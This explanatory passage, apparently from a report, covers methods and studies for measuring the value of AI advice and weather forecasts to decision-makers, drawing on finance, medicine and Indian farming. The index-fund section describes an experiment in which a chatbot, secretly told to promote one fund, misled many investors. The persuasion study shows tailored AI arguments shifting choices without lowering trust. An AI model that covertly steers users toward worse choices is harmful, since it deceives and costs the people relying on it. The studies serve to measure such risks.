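R is the expected payoff of someone who makes the best possible use of the information in parentheses. To estimate it, the evaluator needs a set of past cases, each with the person's decision before seeing any advice, the AI's advice and the true outcome. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the person's decisions alone.
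2. Fit another that predicts it from her decisions and the AI's advice together.
3. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff under each model's prediction.
4. Score both actions against the true outcome and average the difference.

The evaluator should test the models on cases not used to fit them and check that their probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise the models may fit noise, and the advice will appear to add more than it does.

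Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person saw six facts about a house, but the researchers labeled two of them, the year of remodeling and the quality of the materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y," so people had trouble using them. One AI model used all six facts, and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the data for the six-fact model so that the two models had similar average errors, 14.3 and 14.5 percent.

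By the researchers' measure, adding the six-fact model's predictions to people's own guesses could cut the average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other model. In the experiment, people who revised their guesses after seeing the six-fact model's prediction cut their error by 6.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. Both reductions are larger than the calculated ones because the calculation starts from the best possible use of people's first guesses, with habitual errors corrected, while the experiment starts from the guesses themselves.

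The six-fact model did clearly better than the four-fact model only when the interface highlighted the facts most likely to add to what people knew. With highlighting, the six-fact model cut the error by 6.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the four-fact model. If the groups were of similar size, the published averages imply that people without highlighting improved slightly more with the four-fact model. The measure correctly identified which model could help people more, but people needed the highlighting to get the extra benefit.

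The method can also show how much available information people leave unused. Guo and colleagues applied it to judgments by 5,524 people about whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the value of all the information in the data. People's judgments contained about 15 percent without the AI and only about 30 percent after they saw its predictions. In a separate set of chest X-rays, radiologists' written reports and each of five AI models contained useful information that the other lacked.

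A yes-or-no decision reveals little about what a person knows. Two founders may both decide to launch, one nearly certain and the other barely persuaded, but the calculation would treat them as equally well informed, which makes the advice appear to add more than it does. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking people for a probability before they see the advice. If the payoffs are uncertain, evaluators can also apply Blackwell's comparison by checking whether one assistant adds more than another under every reasonable scoring rule.

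### Valuing advice by simulation

Some advice takes decades to show results. An evaluator can't wait until a 22-year-old retires to find out whether an assistant's advice on saving was good, but can simulate her life instead. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

They first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept the messages of 952 people. Separately, they used US data to build a model of working life and retirement that included pay rises, job losses, taxes, Social Security and uncertain investment returns.

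Each of 1,000 simulated people then lived from age 22 until death, or to age 89 at the latest. Every year, the researchers gave each one a set of messages from a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and changed the figures in the messages to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words. A smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts, which the simulated person followed exactly. The model of the economy then determined the next year's income and returns.

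One simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 and had $24,380 in savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investments of perhaps 15 to 25 percent of pay, and a separate account for fun. The smaller model turned this advice into $44,378 for spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for bonds.

This translation adds some error. When the researchers repeated the whole process five times with the same messages, the recommended spending typically varied by $3,220 (the median standard deviation). When they repeated only the translation, it varied by $335. Most of the variation therefore came from GPT-5.2 giving different advice when asked the same question.

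In the simulation, following the advice moved people toward what economists generally recommend. Almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30, while over 20 percent of survey respondents in every age group had less. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, but nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

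The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. Losing a job cut a simulated person's income by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even for people with ample savings. In the economic model's best plan, spending barely fell, because covering such a gap is one purpose of savings. GPT-5.2 was also cautious about spending in retirement, and over 98 percent of the withdrawals it recommended were 4 percent of assets or less. A more detailed prompt written by the researchers produced smoother spending.

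These results describe choices and wealth, which are not the same as payoff. Suppose someone earns $60,000 in each of two years and savings earn no interest. If she spends $40,000 in the first year and $80,000 in the second, she ends the first year $20,000 richer than if she had spent her whole income. But an extra dollar usually matters more when spending is low. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, her plan is only as good as spending about $56,600 in both years, which is about $3,400 a year less than she could have spent by saving nothing.

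GPT-5.2's advice may cause a similar loss. To reproduce its saving recommendations, the researchers had to assume in their model that people value a benefit more if it comes next year than if it comes now. They suggest that the recommendations may be deliberately high because people tend to save less than advisers recommend, but everyone in the simulation followed them exactly. To obtain a decision value, an evaluator would calculate each person's lifetime utility with and without the advice, then convert the difference into a yearly amount of spending, as in the two-year example.

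The simulation also shows that the value of advice can depend on the question. Messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7 percent less wealth at age 60 than messages from those who had. Messages written by women led to 4.1 percent less than those written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks.

To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds came from what men and women had written, and a third came from the label alone. Lower wealth does not prove that women received worse advice, since someone who dislikes risk may prefer fewer stocks. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that AI financial advice has no clear benchmarks, including for how it should vary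 between groups.

Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. Their figures therefore do not measure the advice's realized value, because real people will ignore some of it. They do not measure its potential value either, because an ideal user would reject the advice to cut spending so sharply after losing a job.

The comparison condition is also uncertain. The researchers compared the advice with what respondents said they already did, but 48 percent of respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months, so this baseline may already reflect AI advice. In Blumberg (2026), *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, de Silva says AI is better than the way many people make decisions, such as asking friends and family or searching the internet. The researchers did not simulate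 either alternative.

A simulation also counts only the payoffs in its model, and this one leaves out housing, insurance and borrowing. It therefore assigns no value to advice to pay off a credit card, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the messages people wrote.

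## Testing what users do with the advice in controlled experiments

The simulated savers followed GPT-5.2's recommendations exactly. Real people skip parts of an answer, misread it, or trust it more than they should, so measuring the advice's realized value requires giving it to people and recording what they choose.

In the used-car example, each participant reads the listings for 20 cars and decides which to buy. Each sound car they buy earns 100 points, each faulty one loses 200, and passing on a car earns nothing. Points convert to money at the end. Half of the participants, chosen at random, get the assistant, and the rest use whatever they would otherwise have used. The difference between the two groups' average payoffs estimates the advice's realized value. Paying participants by the payoff table gives them the same goal they are scored on, whereas participants paid a flat fee may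 mainly want to finish.

Before showing the advice, the evaluator asks each participant how likely the car is to have a fault and what they would do, then asks both questions again afterward. Suppose a woman puts the chance of a fault at 20 percent, reads a warning and stays at 20. She either missed the warning or didn't believe it. If she moves to 60 percent and buys the car anyway, she took in the advice but chose badly, because buying stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fault passes one in three.

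Experiments should measure approval separately from choices, because advice can change what people choose without changing how they rate it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their background and values. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, but made no detectable difference to how they rated the AI's quality, correctness or trustworthiness. All the rankings were defensible, so the experiment can't show whether anyone chose better.

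### Trusting too much, or in the wrong places

When people with an assistant earn less than they could have, they may be following it too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate these losses. It measures reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's verdict over her own.

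Suppose a buyer and an assistant each judge 100 cars, and a correct verdict scores one point. They agree on 60 cars and are right about 50 of them. They disagree on the other 40, and for those the car's service history is a good guide to whether the buyer or the assistant is right.

| Cars they disagree on | Number | Assistant right | Buyer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service history | 20 | 18 | 2 |
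| No service history | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The buyer would score 66 alone and 74 if she always followed the assistant. She could score at most 82, by following the assistant on cars with a full history and her own judgment on the rest. She actually follows the assistant on 15 cars of each kind and scores 72 on average.

Someone who followed the assistant just as often, but chose the cases as well as possible, would side with it on all 20 cars with a full history and on 10 of the others, for a score of 78. The buyer therefore lost 4 points by following the assistant too often (82 − 78) and 6 by following it on the wrong cars (78 − 72). Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express them as shares of what a person could gain by combining the two sets of verdicts:

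Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Here R is the best possible score (82), Rᵐ is the best score at the buyer's actual level of reliance (78), B is her actual score (72), and R₀ is the score of the better adviser alone (74). Her reliance loss is 0.5 and her discrimination loss is 0.75. They add up to more than 1 because she scored lower than she would have if she had always followed the assistant. Compared with her own judgment, the advice had a potential value of 16 points and a realized value of 6.

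Counting mistakes in the usual way would give a misleading diagnosis. The buyer accepted wrong advice about 12 times and rejected right advice about 6 times, which looks like too much trust. Suppose a training course persuades her to follow the assistant in only 20 of the 40 disagreements, the ideal number, but she still ignores the service history. Her reliance loss falls to zero, but her score also falls, from 72 to 70, because she needed to learn when to trust the assistant and instead only learned to trust it less.

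Guo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their scores, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by adding their judgment to the AI's.

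These estimates probably overstate discrimination loss. If every case is a unique piece of text, a benchmark calculated from the same data can be set as if a clever user could have known which adviser was better in each case. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. The method also requires users to give a verdict before they see the advice, which could change their final decision. Asking first made no clear difference to accuracy in a third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, where participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. A long conversation is harder to analyze because the user may have no separate verdict by the end.

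### Learning from hits and false alarms

A person who uses the same adviser for months may learn how useful its advice is. The standard cost-loss calculation assumes that she already knows. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (Millner, 2009) instead models users who learn by trial and error whether to use a forecast, repeating choices that have worked for them before. This introduces an adjustment factor that lowers the relative economic value they achieve.

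In the frost example, a grower who always followed the warnings got a relative economic value of 0.58. If a series of false alarms led her to run her heaters after only 70 percent of warnings, and never without one, she would get 0.7 × 0.58, or about 0.40.

In Millner's model, actual users fall furthest short of ideal users when forecasts have intermediate skill and users have intermediate cost-loss ratios. This makes sense because users lose nothing by ignoring a useless forecast and soon notice the benefits of an excellent one. At extreme cost-loss ratios, even ideal users usually gain little from the forecast over their default choice.

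False alarms can also change which warnings are worth giving. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith work out the economics of Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent.

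That assumes the villagers always come. If they come with probability q, the expected cost of a warning when the chance of a wolf is p is:

qC + (1 − q)pL

With probability q they pay C to respond, and otherwise they risk the loss L. Roulston and Smith then let q depend on the boy's threshold for crying wolf, because a lower threshold means more false alarms. In their simplest version, q equals the threshold, so a boy who warns at 10 percent gets a response 10 percent of the time. They also assume at first that every chance of a wolf from 0 to 100 percent is equally common. With their prices, the formula gives these averages:

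| Boy's policy | Villagers respond | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never warns | – | $300 |
| Warns above 10% | Always | $57 |
| Warns above 10% | 10% of the time | $276 |
| Warns above 59% | 59% of the time | $199 |

When villagers react to false alarms in this way, the boy's best warning threshold is 59 percent. If the precaution costs almost nothing, the best threshold is 1/√3, or 58 percent, even though ideal users would want a warning at the slightest risk. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings.

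Holding back warnings is harder to justify when the event is rare. Forecasts seldom give rare events a high probability, so a forecaster with a high threshold would issue almost no warnings. For rare events and users who were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5 percent. The largest saving, more than 50 percent, came with fairly common events, a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and users who were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. The best threshold in that case was about 30 percent.

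The link between q and the threshold is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith describe the real relationship as poorly understood. An evaluator could measure it by randomly assigning people to assistants with different thresholds for saying "see a doctor" or "don't buy this." Each person would have to use the assistant long enough to encounter some false alarms, so the usual experiment with one or two questions would be too short.

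### Where medical advice got lost

Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ both alone and with users. Given the full text of a medical scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Fewer than 34.5 percent of the people who used the models named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2 percent chose the right action. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used the models.

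In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of conversations, averaged over the three models. So the gap of roughly 60 percentage points between the models alone and the people using them had two parts: about 26 points were lost before the model gave its answer, and at least 34 were lost afterward.

Part of the early loss occurred because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the important symptoms. Users added more in seven of those 16, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

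The later loss came from choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 percent were relevant. People listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. This looks like what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, although the experiment did not record people's views before they talked to the model.

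Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on medical licensing benchmark questions about the same conditions on which the people using them scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

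The participants used these models in the autumn of 2024, and there is little evidence yet on whether the public does better with newer ones. The closest thing to a replication is a trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology that compares lay people using an AI model with others using a search engine. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists the trial as completed, and Syfrah says the model is DeepSeek.

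Most work on newer models doesn't involve real users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on how urgently patients needed care. Their average accuracy was 63.6 percent in an exam format and 70.1 percent when they could reply freely to a patient's message, so the format affected the score even without real users.

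Users' training may matter a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. On a case of a rare blood-vessel disease, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits, both of which Bean and colleagues' participants found hard. The diseases were also less familiar, so the model could add more.

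When users leave out symptoms, one obvious remedy is an assistant that asks more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a health assistant designed to do this, and 130 people preferred it to the ordinary model it was based on. They found it more helpful and its questions more relevant. These results again measure approval, and it would take a test like Bean and colleagues' on the same two assistants to find out whether people also made better choices.

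### When the advice is wrong

How much an assistant improves decisions depends partly on what people do when its advice is wrong. Two experiments in 2026 measured this by deliberately giving people bad advice.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Each investor first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into a fund. Provider A then charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3 percent. For someone who invests x each time, the final value is proportional to:

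Provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Whatever the market does, A is better if x is 66 or less and B is better if x is 67 or more, so every choice is clearly right or wrong.

Some investors chose between two funds on their own. Others had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the funds. In two other groups, a person earned a commission for steering the investor toward a particular fund.

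| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the right fund and lowered it by 29.3 when it promoted the wrong one. Telling investors that the bank might profit from their choice did not protect them. The human professionals influenced investors almost as much as the chatbot did, but that group had only 200 investors.

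Bad advice also misled people who could choose well without help. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7 percent chose correctly without advice, but 48.4 percent did when the chatbot promoted the wrong fund. Among those who invested less, 28.1 percent chose correctly without advice, perhaps because they looked only at the management fee. This group had the most to gain from good advice, and between 74 and 86 percent of them chose correctly when a chatbot promoted the right fund.

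Satisfaction ratings hardly reflected the quality of the advice. Investors rated the chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest using unusually low ratings to trigger an audit. This seems reasonable, but an adviser that misled most of its users would still have received a respectable rating.

These results suggest that such a chatbot must promote the better fund more than about 55 percent of the time (29.3 ÷ 52.9) to increase correct choices, assuming people follow it equally readily whether it is right or wrong. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, it was right 99 percent of the time. The danger in this experiment came from the instruction to promote a fund. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose ordinary chatbot had no such instruction, found that advice slightly reduced people's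 errors.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied genuine mistakes by an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated movie, and could always say they didn't know. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all of the questions wrong. The newer GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of them correctly, though all three failed on the hardest.

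In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 6 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people without it. When nothing was at stake, people with access to the AI answered correctly 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it, so some of those with access must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. Their average confidence was 75.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

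Three of the experiments also paid some participants $0.10 for each correct answer and charged them $0.10 for each wrong one. "I don't know" earned nothing, so participants could avoid any loss by giving that answer throughout. With these payments, the decision value can be calculated in money from the published averages. In the fourth experiment, paid participants without the AI were right 27 percent of the time and wrong 32 percent of the time, so they lost about 3 cents over six questions. Those with the AI were right 16 percent of the time and wrong 76 percent of the time, and lost about 36 cents. The realized value of access to the AI was therefore about −$0.33. It was −$0.31 and −$0.35 in the other two experiments with payments.

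This experiment shows how much harm each wrong answer does, not the value of AI advice in general, because the researchers chose questions the model would fail. To estimate the overall value, it would need right and wrong answers in the proportions that users meet in practice. People would have better reason to stop saying "I don't know" if the AI were usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether they would do so to the same extent.

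The experiments also show how a measurement can change the result. In the third one, the researchers asked for people's confidence after every answer, and only 17 percent of the unpaid answers given without AI were "I don't know." In the other four, where they did not ask, the figure was between 32 and 44 percent. The researchers suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing. A careful evaluator would leave out the extra questions for a random part of the sample and check whether the choices differ.

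### What laboratory tasks leave out

Laboratory stakes are usually tiny. In the index-fund experiment, picking the wrong provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, when participants earned £4.46 in total. Bean and colleagues paid everyone £2.25, and nobody in their study was ill. People might check advice more carefully when their own health or savings depend on it. The film experiments partly support this. When participants were reminded of the 10-cent stakes before every question, they consulted the AI 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27, and their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 percent. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI. Nobody has shown what larger stakes would do, and fear may make a patient think less clearly than a participant who is only imagining a headache.

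Laboratory tasks also leave little time to reconsider. The median participant finished the index-fund study in 14 minutes. An actual investor could sleep on the decision, ask a friend or put the same question to another chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants looked anything up elsewhere, so it isn't clear how some of them came to reject the AI's answer.

A single session can't show how trust develops. People may grow more cautious after a few bad experiences, as the villagers did, or stop checking the advice after good ones. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) describes a ten-week portfolio experiment in which some investors received automated recommendations and others had a robo-adviser carry them out by default. This design lets people learn from their results, although the advice came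 from a conventional program rather than a chatbot.

The user's own question is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Every participant in the film experiments asked about the same six details, and Bean and colleagues gave people a written summary of their symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first vague worry and the well-formed question that most tests supply. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors could reach the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the history alone in 66 cases. It also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the advice in borderline cases tended to be less urgent when the question mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms. A worried person might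 well include such a remark, which a standard test question would seldom contain.

People's existing beliefs also affect what they ask. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot (Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to LeCompte), a search engine or no extra source. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it, but the chatbot also strengthened their tendency to look for confirmation. The researchers could observe this tendency only because participants wrote their own questions.

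Participants can bring their own decisions to an experiment, but scoring those decisions usually requires waiting to see how they turn out, as in a field trial.

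## What field studies of forecasts for farmers found

Indian farmers who depend on the monsoon have to decide how much land to plant, and with which crops, before they know when the rains will come. Much of their income for the year depends on the choice. Several research teams have studied whether forecasts changed what these farmers believed, what they did and what they gained. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help if farmers don't believe it, lack the money to act on it, or lose the crop to something it did not cover.

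### Farmers respond where forecasts have skill

The India Meteorological Department predicts the total rainfall of each monsoon, and its forecasts have skill in some parts of the country and none in others. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) compared these forecasts with data that followed the same Indian farmers over several years. Farmers adjusted their planting-time investments more strongly where the forecasts had more skill, and did not respond where the forecasts had none. Those who used skilled forecasts had higher average profits than farmers without forecasts, but their profits also varied more from year to year.

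Farmers had apparently learned how far to trust the forecasts, which participants in a 15-minute experiment have no chance to do. This is an encouraging sign that people can benefit from forecasts in practice, but good and bad forecasts were not assigned to regions at random, so the regions may differ in other ways that affect farming.

Rosenzweig and Udry also calculated that the average farmer invested only a third of the amount that would maximize expected profit. Investing less may be reasonable for a family that could not survive a failed harvest, and a skilled forecast lets such a family invest more in years when the risk is low.

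The effects reached people who owned no land. A later paper, *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019), found that migration and rural wages also responded to forecasts in areas where the forecasts were accurate. Using an economic model, Rosenzweig and Udry calculated that if forecasts throughout India were as skillful as they were in those areas, an accurate one would be worth tens of billions of rupees to farmers and wage workers. Most of the country did not have forecasts that skillful.

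### A trial in 250 villages

The most complete evidence comes from a randomized trial in Telangana, a state in southern India. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a monsoon forecast, 50 to be offered rainfall insurance and 100 to a control group offered neither. About 1,240 households took part.

The forecast, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, predicted about 40 days ahead when the monsoon would reach Telangana. A late monsoon shortens the growing season. In Indian records from 1997 to 2022, a delay of about a week and a half lowered rice yields by 1 to 1.7 percent and cotton yields by 2.6 to 4.3 percent. The researchers told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the actual start of the rains in 37 of the past 50 years.

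Before anyone heard the forecast, each farmer received ten beans and spread them over a calendar to show when the monsoon might arrive. A farmer who was nearly sure of mid-June would put most of the beans there. This recorded each farmer's full prior belief, including how uncertain it was, without requiring the farmer to understand percentages. Some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others did. Those who expected it early had planned for a good season, and in villages without the forecast they invested more than those who expected it later.

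The researchers repeated the task about two weeks after giving out the forecast. In villages without the forecast, farmers' average estimate was about 10 days away from the actual onset. The forecast reduced this error by 26 percent, or about two and a half days. Farmers had moved their estimates toward the forecast without fully adopting it, as they should if they thought it was informative but fallible.

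In 2022, the forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. This was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. The table shows the effect of offering farmers the forecast, measured against farmers with similar expectations who were not offered it. The last column gives the effect for all farmers, regardless of what they expected.

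| Outcome | Expected an early monsoon | Expected an average one | Expected a late one | All farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted (average without forecast: 2.12 hectares) | −0.48 | −0.07 | +0.44 | −0.12 |
| Spending on seed, fertilizer, labor and other inputs ($1,443) | −$130 | −$57 | +$442 | +$26 |
| Index of farm investment, in standard deviations | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.31 | +0.04 |
| Farm profit ($971) | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 | −$213 |
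| Index of economic well-being, in standard deviations | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

### Why the average hides the effect

Averaged over all farmers, the forecast raised spending by $26 on a base of $1,443, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But farmers who had expected a late monsoon increased their spending by 31 percent and were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton, while those who had expected an early monsoon planted 22 percent less land. These responses nearly canceled out, so an evaluator who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that farmers had ignored the forecast.

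The effects canceled out because the same advice can change decisions in opposite directions, depending on what people believed beforehand. Farmers who already expected an average monsoon learned nothing new from the forecast, and their investment and well-being hardly changed. They would have learned something in a year with a very late monsoon, so the trial does not show that forecasts are useless to them.

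An evaluator therefore has to record people's beliefs before giving them advice. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell a farmer who planted more because the forecast was good news from one who had always intended to.

Dividing farmers into groups also gives researchers more chances to find a pattern by luck. Burlig and colleagues registered a plan in advance to use two groups, but switched to three because about 40 percent of farmers expected the monsoon within the dates the forecast covered. They got similar results when they treated expectations as a continuous scale and when they defined the groups by the forecast dates. The evidence is stronger for farmers who received good news. Those who received bad news clearly planted less land, but the declines in their spending and investment index are not statistically significant.

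Prior beliefs also affected how farmers used the insurance, which paid out if the monsoon came late. Farmers who expected an early or average monsoon invested more when insured, but those who expected a late monsoon did not. Burlig and colleagues point out that weak demand for insurance may reflect pessimism about the season and have little to do with the product.

### Better off, with no clear rise in profit

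The forecast raised food consumption by $0.87 per person per month, or 7 percent. Savings minus debts rose by $184 per household and assets by $114, but neither change was statistically significant. Non-food spending fell slightly. The researchers combined these measures and livestock into an index of well-being, which rose by 0.06 standard deviations. For comparison, they cite a large irrigation scheme in Rwanda that raised well-being by 0.11 standard deviations at a much higher cost.

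This gain is small, and the evidence for it is not strong. The index was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048). The rise in food consumption was also significant by itself, but not after the researchers adjusted for testing five outcomes.

Profits are harder to interpret because heavy flooding hit the area in early July, after farmers had planted, and the forecast covered only when the monsoon would start. Farmers who had responded to good news by spending more and growing more valuable crops had more to lose from the flooding. The average effect on profits was a loss of $213, with a 95 percent range from a loss of about $530 to a gain of about $100.

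Among the 46 percent of farmers who reported no flood losses, those whose forecast was good news harvested 57 percent more than similar farmers who received no forecast. Their profits were $498 higher, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not planned to analyze these farmers separately, so the result suggests a plausible explanation but does not confirm it.

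Flooding does not fully explain the results for farmers who received bad news. Their farm profits fell by $401, much more than one would expect from their $130 cut in spending, but their well-being rose the most. Some may have put the money and time they saved into other businesses. Profits from those businesses rose by an average of $80 in this group, though that increase could also be due to chance. An evaluator who measured only farm profit would have concluded that the forecast harmed these households the most.

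### Why one season's profit is a poor test

The team that designed India's 2025 AI forecasts has argued that profits in a single season generally cannot show what a forecast is worth, because all the farmers in a trial share the same weather. Recruiting more farmers does not average out the luck. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that puts the chance of a regional flood at 80 percent.

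Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and a precaution that costs each farmer $200 would prevent a $1,000 flood loss. If nobody would take the precaution without the forecast, acting on the forecast is worth $600 per farmer on average (0.8 × $1,000 minus $200). A trial in one region in one year will show a gain of $800 per farmer if the flood comes and a loss of $200 if it doesn't. Enrolling 100,000 farmers would make that result very precise but no closer to $600. Only trials over several years or in several regions can estimate the $600 average.

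Profit can also be the wrong measure of benefit for risk-averse people. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year, and be better off even if her expected income falls.

Aitken and colleagues propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the number of farmers who change a decision because of one forecast is, on average, no higher than the number who benefit from receiving such forecasts. Decisions are also less noisy than harvests, so a smaller trial can detect a change in them. By this standard, the different responses in Telangana are better evidence of value than the unclear profit results.

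However, the test requires that the forecast's probabilities be calibrated, that the forecast already include whatever farmers think the forecaster knows, and that farmers understand it. Farmers who trust a bad forecast will change their decisions just as readily and end up worse off, as the investors did when a chatbot promoted the wrong fund. The test is therefore reasonable for a forecast with a long record of accuracy, but it would be circular for an adviser whose reliability is in question. The test also counts the people who benefit without measuring how much they gain.

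A change in decisions can still be evidence of a specific benefit. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) summarizes a study in Pakistan in which farmers who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when heavy rain was coming. Holding off was fairly clearly the better choice, because the rain would have watered the fields anyway and could have washed the pesticide off.

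### What farmers would pay

Researchers can measure the value of advice without waiting for a harvest by finding out how much farmers are willing to pay for it. In principle, the most a person would pay is what she expects to gain from the advice, including benefits an evaluator might overlook, such as time saved or peace of mind.

When asked what they would pay for a forecast, farmers may understate the amount in the hope of a bargain. Researchers usually avoid this with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The farmer states the most she would pay, and a price is then drawn at random. If it is no higher than her stated maximum, she buys at that price. Otherwise, she cannot buy. Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by telling the truth.

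In the Telangana trial, farmers were willing to pay an average of $1.08 for the forecast. Food consumption alone rose by about $4.60 per month for an average-sized household. If that estimate is right, the gain covered the price of the forecast in about a week. Burlig and colleagues suggest that farmers may have bid low because they could hear the forecast from a neighbor who bought it.

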